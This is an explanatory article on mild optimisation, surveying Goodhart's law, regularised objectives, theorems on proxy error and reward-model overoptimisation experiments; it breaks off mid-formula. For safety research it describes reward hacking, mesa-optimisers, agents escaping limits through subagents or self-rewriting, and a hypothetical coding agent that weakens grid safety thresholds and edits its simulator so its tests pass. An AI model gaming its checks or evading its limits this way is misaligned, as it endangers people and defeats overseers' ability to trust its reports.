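# Mild optimisation: limiting how hard an AI system pursues its objective

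## What mild optimisation asks of an AI system

Mild optimisation is the attempt to build AI systems that pursue a goal well enough and then stop. The usual illustration comes from Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an entry in an online encyclopaedia of AI alignment. Someone asks an advanced AI system to paint one car pink, and it does so and then stops. It doesn't fill the galaxy with pink cars or spend further resources on the twentieth decimal place of its score. Mild optimisation is also called soft optimisation, regularised optimisation and good-not-great optimisation.

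The car example belongs to wider research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities at least as broad as a person's. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes a system that carries out limited orders from people rather than pursuing long-term aims on its own authority. In *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, the alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016) asked how such a system could paint all cars pink without turning everything within its reach into pink-painted cars.

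Designers give an AI system a number to increase, and a capable system can nearly always increase it a little more, but the number is seldom exactly what the designers want. In a short definition for the forum LessWrong, plex and TurnTrout (2020) present mild optimisation as a way to reduce the effects of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it measured once someone optimises it.

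### Objectives, proxies and pressure

An objective is the quantity that designers build or train a system to increase, such as the score in a racing game. A utility function is an objective that assigns a number to states of the world, such as the number of pink cars in existence. True utility is what the designers want, whether or not anyone can write it down. In the racing game, it might be a fast and well-driven race. The score is then a proxy, an objective that stands in for true utility but only partly matches it.

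Developers of language models face the same gap. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) represents human preferences as a "gold" reward that nobody ever observes. Developers instead fit a proxy reward to comparisons in which a person picks the better of two answers. More comparisons improve the proxy but don't turn it into the gold reward.

Optimisation pressure is how strongly a process selects for high scores on the objective. A simple way to apply it to a language model is best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers, a scoring program ranks them, and the user sees only the top one. When n is 1 there is no optimisation pressure, and the pressure grows as n increases.

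Researchers often gauge pressure by how far it has moved a system's behaviour from its starting point. Their usual yardstick is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. If q is the distribution of outputs before optimisation and p the distribution after it, then

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln( p(x) / q(x) ),

where the sum runs over all possible outputs x. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) gives the same definition with an integral, for continuous quantities. Take a model that answers "yes" to some question half the time, and a scorer that always prefers "yes". Best-of-3 sampling raises the share of "yes" to 87.5%, for a divergence of about 0.32. Best-of-10 raises it to 99.9%, and the divergence to about 0.69, close to the most that this two-answer model can reach.

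According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on training models from human preferences, researchers monitor the KL divergence during training, partly because a very large value can indicate a bug or a broken model. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model itself to earn more reward, typically produces a much larger divergence than best-of-n sampling does. The KL divergence measures only how much the model has changed, so a large value can accompany better answers and a small value can accompany a harmful one.

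### Maximise U minus λ times R

A regulariser is a term or rule that designers add to an objective to discourage extreme solutions. Many of the proposals for mild optimisation share one form:

maximise U − λR.

Here U is the objective and R is the regulariser, which measures something the designers want less of. R could be the KL divergence from a trusted model, how much the system changes the world (an impact measure) or how long it takes. The number λ (lambda) sets how much a unit of R counts against U.

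Suppose an AI system picks the plan with the highest U − λR, where U is the probability that at least one car ends up pink and R counts units of paint, labour and energy. A plain plan paints the car and checks it once, with U at 0.99 and R at 1. An obsessive plan repaints and re-inspects the car for weeks, with U at 0.999 and R at 50. Doing nothing gives zero for both. With λ at zero, the obsessive plan wins. With λ at 0.001, the plain plan wins by 0.989 to 0.949. With λ at 1, the plain plan scores −0.01, so the system does nothing. Any λ between roughly 0.0002 and 0.99 leads the system to choose the plain plan, as people want. That range is wide here only because someone wrote down all the plans in advance.

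Another possible plan is for the system to obtain its paint and labour from the neighbours. If R counts only what the system itself owns, this plan scores 0.999 on U and zero on R, so it has the highest total at every positive λ. The designers have changed what the system maximises, but it is still maximising, and it can reach a high total through a gap in R just as effectively as through a gap in U.

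*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* limits optimisation pressure by having the system maximise the proxy subject to a fixed cap, K, on the KL divergence. Satisficers, which accept any option above a threshold, and quantilisers, which choose at random among good actions, change the rule for choosing instead of adding a penalty. Notation also varies between papers. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) divides the KL penalty by λ, so a larger λ there means a weaker limit.

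### Training, choosing among outputs, and planning

Optimisation enters an AI system at more than one place, and a limit at one of them may leave the others alone.

Training is the most familiar form of optimisation. A procedure repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers so that its behaviour scores better. Designers can stop the procedure early, or use a model too small to fit the objective beyond a certain point. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) recommends such a limit on principle, because nobody can know in advance when optimising the proxy will become harmful or how capable a system must be before people lose control of it.

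Choosing among outputs happens after training, as in best-of-n sampling, and the obvious way to limit it is to use a smaller n. In planning, the running system itself searches possible courses of action and picks the one it predicts will score best.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) explains why training and planning need separate treatment. Training can produce a model that is itself an optimiser, which the paper calls mesa-optimisation, and that model's objective may differ from the one its developers trained it on. A developer could therefore stop training early, keep the KL divergence small, and still end up with a system that plans as hard as it can.

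### The problem as MIRI posed it in 2016

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a research agenda by Jessica Taylor, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch, contains the fullest early statement of the problem, in section 2.7. Their employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduced the agenda in *New paper* (July 2016) as a survey of eight lines of research. For mild optimisation, the question was how to design systems that "try as hard as necessary but no harder".

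Taylor and her co-authors give three examples. A system told to make paperclips uses every resource it has to make as many as physics allows. A system told to make exactly 1,000 spends every resource on checking that it made 1,000 and that its sensors weren't faulty. A third system, with a penalty for side effects, devotes its resources to keeping bystanders from noticing it while it works. Neither a finite target nor a penalty on side effects solves the problem, because all three systems lack a point at which further effort stops being worthwhile.

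Taylor and colleagues observed that many AI systems of the time were already mild because they lacked the resources and capabilities to be anything else. They gave the example of a program that learns to play video games for points. A weak learner plays more or less as the programmers hoped, since ordinary play is the best it can find. A stronger one may discover glitches that yield enormous scores, and then it ignores the parts of the game that the programmers cared about. The objective has the same flaw in both cases, but the weak learner can't exploit it. Developers can't count on weakness to keep systems mild as they improve, and the field's classical aim is to push objectives as high as possible.

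There were working examples of deliberate mildness in 2016, but they were ad hoc. Engineers stopped training early so that a model wouldn't fit the noise in its data. Makers of chess programs limited search depth so that human players could enjoy the game. Both methods work by limiting capability. Taylor and colleagues hoped for a method that didn't simply make the system less capable. They suggested building game environments with bugs that only a very clever sequence of moves can exploit, and looking for methods that score well without exploiting them. They also conceded that it was unclear how to regularise against optimising too hard, because it was unclear how to measure optimisation.

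### Mildness, limited goals and low impact

It is easy to confuse mildness with two neighbouring properties, and Arbital keeps all three apart.

A limited goal, or "task", is one that a system can satisfy as fully as possible in a bounded region of space, in limited time and with limited effort. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* takes its example from Disney's sorcerer's apprentice, with a broomstick ordered to fill a cauldron before one o'clock. The broomstick's utility is 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full and 0 otherwise. Even this goal is not limited, because the broomstick maximises *expected* utility and can never be completely certain that the cauldron is full. Its cameras might be broken or its memory corrupt. Another bucket always makes success slightly more probable, so the broomstick keeps pouring and floods the workshop. The goal becomes limited in Arbital's sense if the rule instead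 accepts any plan with at least a 95% chance of success. But that rule only permits a modest plan and doesn't require one, so the broomstick could still flood the workshop.

Arbital's *Low impact* defines a low-impact system as one that avoids disastrous side effects by avoiding large side effects in general. If its task were to paint cars pink, it wouldn't use self-replicating nanomachines that keep replicating after the last car is painted. Mildness concerns how hard the system searches for anything, including ways to have less impact.

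This is why Arbital argues for combining them. A low-impact system that isn't mild will search as hard as it can for the plan with the lowest measured impact. If the measure has even a subtle flaw, that plan may be a bizarre one that exploits the flaw, as in the example of the neighbours' paint above. A mild system settles for an impact that is low enough, so it is less likely to find such a plan. Conversely, a mild system with no impact penalty might settle on a plan that took little effort to find but turns the galaxies pink. A limited goal isn't enough by itself either, because the broomstick would keep pouring water to make it more certain that the cauldron is full.

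Limits such as mild optimisation are fallbacks, and nobody should plan on needing them. A perfect impact measure would arguably make mildness unnecessary, and Arbital accepts that a measure able to withstand unlimited pressure is the ideal. It still recommends following computer security practice by trying to make each part safe on its own, then assuming that it contains a flaw anyway and designing the rest to cope. Taylor and colleagues similarly argue that a superintelligent system with conservative concepts, low impact and mild optimisation would be much easier to use safely than a literal maximiser. That seems right, but it assumes that someone can build a system with each of these properties.

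### Four tests for a proposal

A workable form of mild optimisation should leave the system useful and limit the harm when the objective is wrong. It should still apply when the system delegates tasks or modifies itself. It should not depend on the system's model of human values, because it is meant to be a safeguard in case that model is wrong.

A mildly optimising system must still be useful, which rules out a system that does nothing. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety research, expects limits on the amount of optimisation to reduce performance significantly, because they restrict planning and execution across the board. It does not expect the benefits to justify this loss. This is a forecast, as the document also notes that most such designs had not been tested in frontier systems. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*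 (2026) gives some theoretical grounds for optimism. In its model, a sufficiently capable agent with a proxy objective of any realistic length causes catastrophe, but an agent under tight enough constraints can use the same kind of proxy to do better than the status quo. The model therefore has a useful range between inaction and catastrophe, although finding that range in practice is a separate problem.

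Whether a limit contains the harm from a wrong objective depends heavily on where the errors lie. The hope behind mild optimisation, as the DeepMind document puts it, is that exploiting a flawed reward takes more optimisation pressure than finding the behaviour people wanted. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* contains a small exact model in which this hope holds in one case and fails in another. The system starts with a true reward of 0.3085. When the proxy overrates outputs that are rare at first, moderate optimisation raises true reward to about 0.666, and weakening the penalty further brings it down to 0.398. When the proxy's largest error is on an output that is already common, even a tightly bounded method of steering the system can reach a proxy reward of 0.870 with a true reward of only 0.042. Mild optimisation therefore protects against errors on rare outputs but does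 little about errors on common ones, which even a mild search finds easily.

Delegation and self-modification matter because they may let an AI system bring about hard optimisation with little effort of its own. In an example from Arbital, a very intelligent person who doesn't want to do a job builds an AGI to do it, since that takes only a bounded amount of effort. An AI system that limits its own effort might likewise build a subagent, another system that acts for it, without any such limits. Or it might rewrite itself as a maximiser. A limit deals with both cases if it counts the optimisation done by subagents and the system has no reason to remove it. Building an equally mild subagent could be acceptable.

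The test on human values is whether the limit can fail together with the objective it backs up. People want mild optimisation because a system's understanding of their values may be wrong. If the limit relies on the same understanding to decide which effects are harmful, one mistake can corrupt both the objective and the limit. A value-neutral limit is one that a system can compute without information about what humans value. It is hard to make impact measures value-neutral. Painting a car pink causes its owner to notice, and painting it with nanomachines causes the nanomachines to spread. Both are consequences of finishing the job, and the plainest way to tell them apart is that people mind the second. A penalty on elapsed time is an attractive candidate because measuring time needs no such judgement.

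## How strong optimisation magnifies an error in the objective

If an objective is at most slightly wrong about every course of action open to an AI system, maximising it provably does only slight harm. But an objective can be accurate for nearly every course of action and wildly wrong for a few, and a system that maximises it may well pick one of the few. One way to put the case for mild optimisation is that a maximiser needs its objective to be exactly right, whereas a system with a limit on its optimisation needs it to be only almost right. That is false if taken literally, because whether "almost right" is good enough depends on where the errors are and how far the system searches.

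### Four forms of Goodhart's law

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes four mechanisms covered by Goodhart's law: regressional, causal, extremal and adversarial. It draws on earlier work by David Manheim and Garrabrant.

Regressional Goodhart occurs whenever the proxy and the goal are imperfectly correlated. Suppose a coach picks basketball players by height alone. Taller people tend to play better, but the tallest candidates will usually turn out worse than their height would lead the coach to expect. Choosing the highest scorers on any such proxy partly means choosing people whose scores overstate their ability. If each score is the candidate's true ability plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with mean 0 and the same spread, a candidate who scores 3 has an expected ability of 1.5. The coach still gets a better team by choosing high scorers, but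 not as good a team as the coach would expect from the scores.

A Bayesian estimate, which adjusts each score for the noise it probably contains, removes this predictable disappointment and sometimes also improves the choice. Demski and Garrabrant give a case in which true ability has a variance of 1 and the score is equally likely to be exactly 10 too high or 10 too low. A candidate who scores 10.5 then almost certainly has an ability of 0.5, and one who scores −8 almost certainly has an ability of 2, so the lower scorer is the better pick. However, such estimates often require too much computation, and they are trustworthy only if the truth is among the possibilities that the estimator considers.

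Causal Goodhart occurs when the proxy and the goal are correlated but raising the proxy doesn't raise the goal. People carry umbrellas on rainy days, so umbrellas are a decent guide to rain, but carrying one doesn't make it rain. A system can rely on a correlation like this if it only picks among existing situations, but it may break the correlation if it acts to raise the proxy.

In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes a system out of the range in which the proxy and the goal were correlated. The tallest people in the world often have a growth disorder, which can make it hard for them to run, but a coach who recruits by height from one school would never find this out. This form is especially worrying because the proxy works under weak optimisation, so behaviour can change sharply with little or no warning. In principle, a good enough probability distribution over the possible dangers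 would solve the problem, but Demski and Garrabrant doubt that anyone could trust a distribution to evaluate proposals that a search has selected for scoring well under that same distribution.

Adversarial Goodhart occurs when other agents deliberately manipulate the proxy. These agents can arise within the optimisation process, because a search through a large and varied enough space of plans or programs is bound to include some that carry out adversarial strategies.

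The four forms tend to appear in this order as optimisation gets stronger. Any selection produces regressional errors. Causal errors require a system that intervenes in the world, and extremal errors require one that can reach unusual situations. Adversaries that arise from a system's own search appear only once the search is powerful, and those that already exist have a reason to wait until testing is over before acting. The order is rough, since people game exam scores and search rankings without any powerful optimiser. Still, a developer who has dealt with noise in a proxy may not yet have seen the more dangerous failures.

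### One bad plan in 10,000

Limits on optimisation address extremal Goodhart more directly than the other forms of Goodhart's law. In a simple numerical example of extremal Goodhart, an AI system generates plans at random and carries out the one that scores highest. Ordinary plans have accurate scores, distributed uniformly between 0 and 1. One plan in 10,000 scores 10 but is actually worth −100.

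If the system compares n plans, the chance that none of them is bad is 0.9999ⁿ. In that case, the best of them is worth n/(n+1) on average. Otherwise the system picks a bad plan and gets −100. The expected true value is therefore

0.9999ⁿ × n/(n+1) − 100 × (1 − 0.9999ⁿ).

| Plans compared (n) | Chance of picking a bad plan | Expected score | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.50 | 0.49 |
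| 10 | 0.1% | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 1% | 1.08 | −0.015 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 1.86 | −8.6 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 6.69 | −62.8 |
| 100,000 | 99.995% | 10.00 | −99.995 |

Comparing ten plans is much better than taking the first one that comes up, though the best number is nine. Comparing 100 is worse than taking the first, and comparing 100,000 makes disaster almost certain. Further search adds less and less benefit, but the danger keeps growing. Going from 10 plans to 100 improves the best ordinary plan by only about 0.08, but it makes the system about ten times as likely to come across a bad one.

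The score rises in every row, so anyone watching only the score would see nothing wrong. The score is also accurate by the usual standards, since it is off by 110 on only one plan in 10,000, an average error of 0.011. A system that picks plans at random will rarely pick one that is scored wrongly, but a system that picks the highest-scoring of all possible plans will always pick a plan with this error.

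These results depend on how bad the rare plan is. If it were worth 0 rather than −100, comparing 100 plans would still give an expected true value of 0.98. The results also assume that the system draws its plans at random. A planner that searches directly for high scores could find the bad plan after far fewer than 10,000 tries.

### Attributes that the proxy leaves out

The calculation assumes that a terrible plan scores well. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Avoiding the Midas Touch*, explain why this might happen. In their model, people care about a set of attributes of the world, but designers can tell a robot about only some of them. True utility rises with every attribute, while the robot's proxy utility rises only with those it includes.

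The attributes compete for shared resources. Formally, a state of the world s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is a function that increases with every attribute. Once the resources are fully used, increasing one attribute means decreasing another. Each attribute also has a minimum. The robot changes the world gradually until its proxy reaches its maximum or is rising without limit.

If the world settles into a final state, every attribute that the proxy leaves out ends up at its minimum. If one of them were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes. That would increase the proxy, so the state couldn't have been final. The robot lowers the omitted attributes to free resources, and it doesn't need to be hostile to anything that people care about.

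For example, suppose a robot runs a factory, and people care about its output (x) and the air quality (y), measured relative to today's levels. Resources allow any combination with x + y ≤ 4. True utility is −2⁻ˣ − 2⁻ʸ, so each further improvement in either attribute matters less than the last. Today both are at 0 and utility is −2. The robot's proxy includes only output. The robot first uses the spare resources to raise output to 4, which improves utility to about −1.06. After that, it can only raise output by letting the air get worse. At x = 5 and y = −1, utility is about −2.03, slightly worse than at the start. If the minimum for air quality is −6, the robot stops at x = 10, where utility is about −64. If the minimum is −10, utility falls to about −1,024.

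Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that driving an attribute to its minimum isn't necessarily bad, since people may not care much about it. Their main theorem shows when severe harm is guaranteed. It requires that, for every level of utility u, the set of states that are both possible and worth at least u is compact, meaning closed and bounded. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction has to make it either impossible or undesirable. Then, for any u, however low, full optimisation brings utility down to u or lower if the minimum of an attribute missing from the objective is low enough. This is true whichever attributes the designers included and whatever search method the robot uses.

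The factory satisfies a simpler set of conditions, which they show are sufficient. Utility and resource use are each a sum of separate terms, one for each attribute. Every extra unit of an attribute uses at least some fixed amount of resources, and the utility gained per unit of resources falls towards zero as an attribute increases.

The theorem concerns proxies that leave something out. A proxy that includes everything but gets the weights slightly wrong can do far better. Suppose the factory's designers include air quality but give it only 90% of its proper weight. The robot then settles at roughly x = 2.08 and y = 1.92. True utility is −0.5007, just below the best possible value of −0.5, whereas leaving air quality out lowers true utility by more than 63. So, at least in this model, a maximiser's objective can have slightly wrong weights but must include everything people care about.

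The model also provides a limited argument for mildness. Suppose that the proxy covers the attributes that currently give people the most utility per unit of resources, and that the robot never needlessly lowers an attribute the proxy omits. Then, under some further smoothness conditions, every gain on the proxy within some region around the starting state is also a gain in true utility. The theorem doesn't specify the size of this region. Without the assumption about needless damage, even a very short run is unsafe in the worst case, because the robot could raise the proxy slowly while lowering an omitted attribute extremely fast. The only guaranteed way to avoid a loss is then to switch the robot off at once.

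### When almost right is good enough

The opposing result comes from work on AI systems that can modify themselves. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) considers an agent that maximises perfectly but is slightly wrong about what it should maximise. The agent chooses a policy, a rule for what to do in every situation. If its estimate of every policy's value is within ε of the truth, the policy it chooses is at most 2ε worse than the best one.

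For the proof, let V(π) be the true value of a policy π and W(π) its value according to the proxy. Let p be the policy with the highest proxy value and p* the policy with the highest true value. Then

V(p) ≥ W(p) − ε ≥ W(p*) − ε ≥ V(p*) − 2ε.

The first and last steps use the assumption that V and W never differ by more than ε. The middle step holds because p has the highest proxy value. With ε = 0.05, the worst case is that the proxy rates both the best policy, worth 0.90, and another policy, worth 0.80, at 0.85. The agent might then choose the worse one and lose 0.10.

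The same holds for an error at each step of a long task. If the proxy is wrong by at most ε per step, and the agent discounts each further step by a factor γ, the loss is at most 2ε/(1−γ). Tětek and colleagues show that this bound is tight, using an agent with two actions. One is worth 1 per step and the other 1 − 2ε, but the proxy gives both 1 − ε, so the agent may choose the worse action forever. If the agent can get at most 1 per step, its total can't exceed 1/(1−γ), so the loss is at most a fraction 2ε of that maximum. With a 1% error per step, the agent loses at most 2% of the maximum, however little it discounts the future.

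This result means that a maximiser does not need an exactly right objective, even at unlimited optimisation pressure with no regulariser. Its weakness is that the error must be at most ε for *every* policy. In the example of the 10,000 plans, the average error is 0.011 but the largest is 110, so ε is 110 and the bound permits a loss of 220. The actual loss is about 101, so the bound is correct but useless. In the factory, the proxy's error grows as the air gets worse, and no small ε covers every state the robot can reach.

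Developers can check a proxy only on behaviour they have seen or thought of. A proxy learned from data is usually accurate on cases that resemble its training data, but it can fail on others. *Take Goodhart Seriously* describes an image classifier that has learned to associate insects with leafy backgrounds and may fail when an insect appears against a different background. Many models fit the same finite data equally well but disagree on other cases. A policy that scores far higher on the proxy than every familiar policy probably differs from them in some important way, so developers have the least reason to assume that the proxy's error is small for the policies a maximiser is most likely to choose.

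The proof also works for a smaller set of policies. If a limit keeps the system within a set, and the proxy is within ε of true utility on that set, the system loses at most 2ε compared with the best policy in the set. A defensible version of the claim about precision is therefore that, with a limit, the proxy must be almost right only about what the limit allows, rather than about everything the system could do. The system may still miss better policies outside the set, and the guarantee fails if the proxy is badly wrong about a policy inside it, even a familiar one.

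A policy that falls 2ε short of the best one can leave people better or worse off than they would have been without the system. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, criticise theoretical work for measuring losses against the best case. For example, a system that achieves 8 when the best possible result is 10 has helped people if the result without it would have been 3, and harmed them if it would have been 9.

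They propose two other reference points. The baseline value is what people get if nobody deploys the system. The orthogonal value is what people would get from a simple course of events unrelated to their preferences. In the computer game Minecraft, for instance, such an event might be filling the world with random blocks, which would destroy a city that a player had spent years building. Performance is catastrophic to degree η, between 0 and 1, if it falls at least a fraction η of the way from the baseline value to the orthogonal value. In their small grid world example, the baseline is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so a result of 3.9 is catastrophic to degree 0.5.

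With these reference points, we can say when the 2ε bound rules out catastrophe. If the system can leave things as they would have been without it, the best policy is at least as good as the baseline, so the system can't end up more than 2ε below it. In the grid world, an ε below 1.95 would rule out a fall of half the distance.

Tětek and colleagues also consider an agent that knows the right objective but accepts any choice within ε of the best. If it can modify itself, it may accept a change that does enormous damage far in the future, because discounting makes the damage look small today. By step t, the loss can be as large as ε/γᵗ⁻¹, up to everything the agent could still obtain. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, no guarantee remains after about 45 steps. This is a worst case, but it means that imperfect optimisation alone is not a safe form of mildness.

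### How much information a safe objective needs

The 2ε bound raises the question of whether designers could ever make a proxy accurate enough, which Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy try to answer in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. In their model, each possible outcome has a true reward between −1 and 1. The designers fix a proxy before the agent learns about its environment. The agent then learns everything about the environment and maximises the proxy. The objective is consequentialist, meaning it depends only on outcomes, not on how the agent brings them about.

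One example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its proxy objective is based on the number of power outages and whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds to reduce shutdowns and modifies the simulator so that the code still passes. These changes create a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. An incompetent agent would be much safer, because it would struggle to get even one change accepted.

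The model compares an agent's results with those of an "uninformed" policy, which contains no information about the environment or about people's preferences. The standard example is a randomly initialised neural network, which achieves little but does little damage. An agent that knows the environment perfectly and maximises a reward unrelated to what people want is at the other extreme. Performance counts as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold t between these two levels.

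Their first theorem gives a minimum for the information that a proxy must carry about the true reward if a full maximiser is to stay above the threshold:

information in bits ≥ (1/a) × KL(t‖v).

Here v is the average true reward from maximising an unrelated reward, plus half its standard deviation. KL(t‖v) is the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability t and one that lands heads with probability v. This divergence grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The number a is the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any single specified outcome, averaged over the environments it might face.

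Dividing by a, the chance that a given outcome is reachable, makes the requirement much larger. The designers don't know in advance which outcomes the agent will be able to reach, so describing one safe outcome isn't enough. The proxy must in effect rank a long list of alternatives correctly. If each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being reachable, the agent has to go through about a million safe outcomes before it finds one it can use.

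The theorem alone doesn't show that the requirement is out of reach. With t = 0.5, v = 0.001 and a = one in a billion, the formula gives about 4 billion bits, or 500 megabytes. This is a lot to collect through yes-or-no judgements, which supply at most one bit each, but it isn't absurd. The paper suggests much larger numbers. Specifying one outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, since an outcome is a whole history of requests, data and logs, and the list might need millions or billions of entries. The conclusion that no realistic objective is safe depends on these illustrative estimates.

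The result also depends on rewards for different outcomes being statistically independent, so that learning about one outcome reveals nothing about another. People's preferences aren't like this, since someone who dislikes one blackout will probably dislike a similar one. A second theorem allows for groups of similar outcomes that all have the same reward, with independence only between groups. The formula keeps the same form, but *a* now refers to the chance of reaching a group. The paper argues that this chance needn't be any higher, because similar outcomes may all be reachable or unreachable together. That is plausible for near-identical outcomes and less so for broad groups. The paper leaves richer kinds of generalisation to future work, although a good proxy would get most of its accuracy from them.

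The third theorem, Goldilocks' Law, shows that the model has a useful range between inaction and catastrophe. The agent now maximises pressure × expected proxy reward, minus the KL divergence between its behaviour and a random choice among the best uninformed policies, rather than the proxy alone. For any limit on the proxy's information, however small, there is a proxy within that limit and a positive level of pressure at which the agent does better than every uninformed policy. The theorem assumes that the sets of policies and outcomes are finite and that some of the best uninformed policies sometimes turn out better than others. If they were always equally good, a little information would not help the agent choose among them.

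On its own, this shows only that a constrained agent can beat an uninformed one. Showing that it can also beat a full maximiser requires the first theorem as well. If the proxy carries less information than that theorem needs, full maximisation falls below the threshold t, which is never higher than the uninformed level. The constrained agent then does better than both no optimisation and full optimisation, as in the table of plans above. The result guarantees only that a suitable proxy and level of pressure exist, and the improvement might be tiny.

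The theorems also don't cover systems whose designers keep correcting the objective as they watch the agent at work, an approach the authors regard as a promising alternative. The theorems don't settle what happens when developers train a model for a limited time and then deploy it without further training, as they commonly do, because such a model may not be maximising any fixed objective.

### Whether designers can find the breaking point in advance

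If moderate optimisation is best, designers need to know where to stop. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Antoine Maier, Aude Maier and Tom David recommend a limit on training because designers can't know this beforehand. The paper relies on other researchers' theorems about the gap between a proxy and the true goal, particularly the gap's tail (how often extreme values occur).

If extreme values of the true goal are more common than extreme errors, a very high score usually indicates a very good result, and optimisation remains useful. As extreme errors become relatively more common, high scores increasingly come from error. The correlation between score and goal among the top scorers can then fall to zero, which makes further optimisation useless, or become negative, which makes it harmful. In some cases the expected true value falls without limit. These results have been proved for particular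 families of probability distributions. Heavy-tailed errors can also undermine a KL penalty.

Maier, Maier and David contribute an argument rather than a new theorem. They argue that designers would have to know the tail of the error to know which case applies. That would require a mathematical description of the true goal, and designers who had one wouldn't need a proxy. The three also argue that harmful optimisation is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because human preferences are complex and a proxy leaves many aspects of behaviour unconstrained. This second claim is a judgement about how errors are likely to be distributed, and it is less secure than the claim that designers can't know which case applies.

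The example with the plans shows how hard it can be to detect the breaking point. Suppose the bad plan turns up once in a million draws instead of once in 10,000. The best number of plans to compare then rises from nine to about 99. A tester who examines 1,000 random plans has a 90% chance of seeing no bad plan if the rate is one in 10,000, and a 99.9% chance if it is one in a million. Seeing no bad plan is therefore weak evidence about which rate applies, even though the best number of plans to compare differs by a factor of eleven.

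The paper suggests that the limit should leave a safety margin, but someone who can't locate the breaking point can't tell how large a margin is enough. The argument is a good reason to want a limit but gives little help in setting one. It also leaves open whether developers could estimate the breaking point from experiments on similar systems. Researchers have measured such turning points in language models by using a second scoring program as a stand-in for the true goal.

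## What experiments show about optimising a proxy too hard

To find the point at which further optimisation becomes harmful, researchers have to measure both the proxy and the true goal at several levels of optimisation pressure. Few experiments do this. Many show only that a system exploited its proxy, not whether a milder system would have done better.

### A reward model in place of people

Human judgements are too expensive to collect in the numbers that such measurements need. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human judges with a reward model, which scores answers according to how much people would like them, and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). It judged 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million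 to 3 billion parameters, to predict its judgements. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, by best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold model's scores.

With both methods the gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the proxy score went on rising. Two formulas fitted the results well. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gain in gold score is

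best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d).

Here α reflects how much the early optimisation helps, and β how fast the proxy's errors reduce that benefit. Both depend on the method and the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

According to the best-of-n formula, the whole gain is lost at twice the distance d of the peak, or four times the KL divergence. But the divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. If the gold score peaked at 1,000 answers, it would still be at 91% of its peak at 60,000, and losing the whole gain would require comparing about 50 billion answers. In the formula for reinforcement learning, the whole gain is lost at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. Because d grew roughly in proportion to the number of training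 steps, a developer would lose the whole gain by training for only about 2.7 times as long as was best. These are extrapolations from fitted curves, and the curve for reinforcement learning probably fails close to the starting point.

Reinforcement learning also reached a higher peak than best-of-n sampling, but at a much larger KL divergence. A cap on KL divergence that suits one method may therefore be much too loose or too tight for the other.

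Larger proxies, and proxies trained on more comparisons, led to higher gold scores and smaller falls in those scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. The size of the language model being optimised mattered less than the researchers expected. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, because it started from better answers, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. The researchers compared only these two sizes. They thought both models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and they warn that the curves may not hold for systems that can.

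Developers can also improve the proxy during reinforcement learning, which repairs the objective instead of limiting how hard the system pursues it. If they collect fresh judgements and train a new proxy k times, the formula predicts an extra gain of βd ln k, assuming that α and β stay the same each time.

The experiment measures the gap between the proxy and the gold model, but the gold model is itself a stand-in for people and can differ from what they want. For instance, people sometimes prefer an answer that only appears to do what they asked. The gold model and the proxies also came from the same family of models, so they may share mistakes that don't show up in the gold score. For both reasons, the real fall could start earlier than the measured one.

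### Newer models and larger searches

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* describes a similar experiment with newer and larger models. The gold model has 70 billion parameters, and the proxies have 0.6 to 4 billion. The researchers collected 8,192 answers to each of 128 test prompts and let each proxy choose from some or all of them. They wanted to know how the best achievable gold score depends on M, the number of comparisons used to train the proxy.

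The peak grew in line with the square root of ln M. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the peaks, against 57.1% for a formula proportional to M. A formula using ln M itself did almost as well, at 99.0%, so the exact shape is uncertain. Under either logarithmic formula, extra data brings sharply diminishing returns. Under the square-root formula, repeating the improvement from raising M from 600 to 300,000 would take about 1.2 billion comparisons. The pattern held when added noise reversed about a third of the labels.

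The paper also offers a way to choose the limit on optimisation. In its mathematical model, the gain in gold score can't exceed

σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

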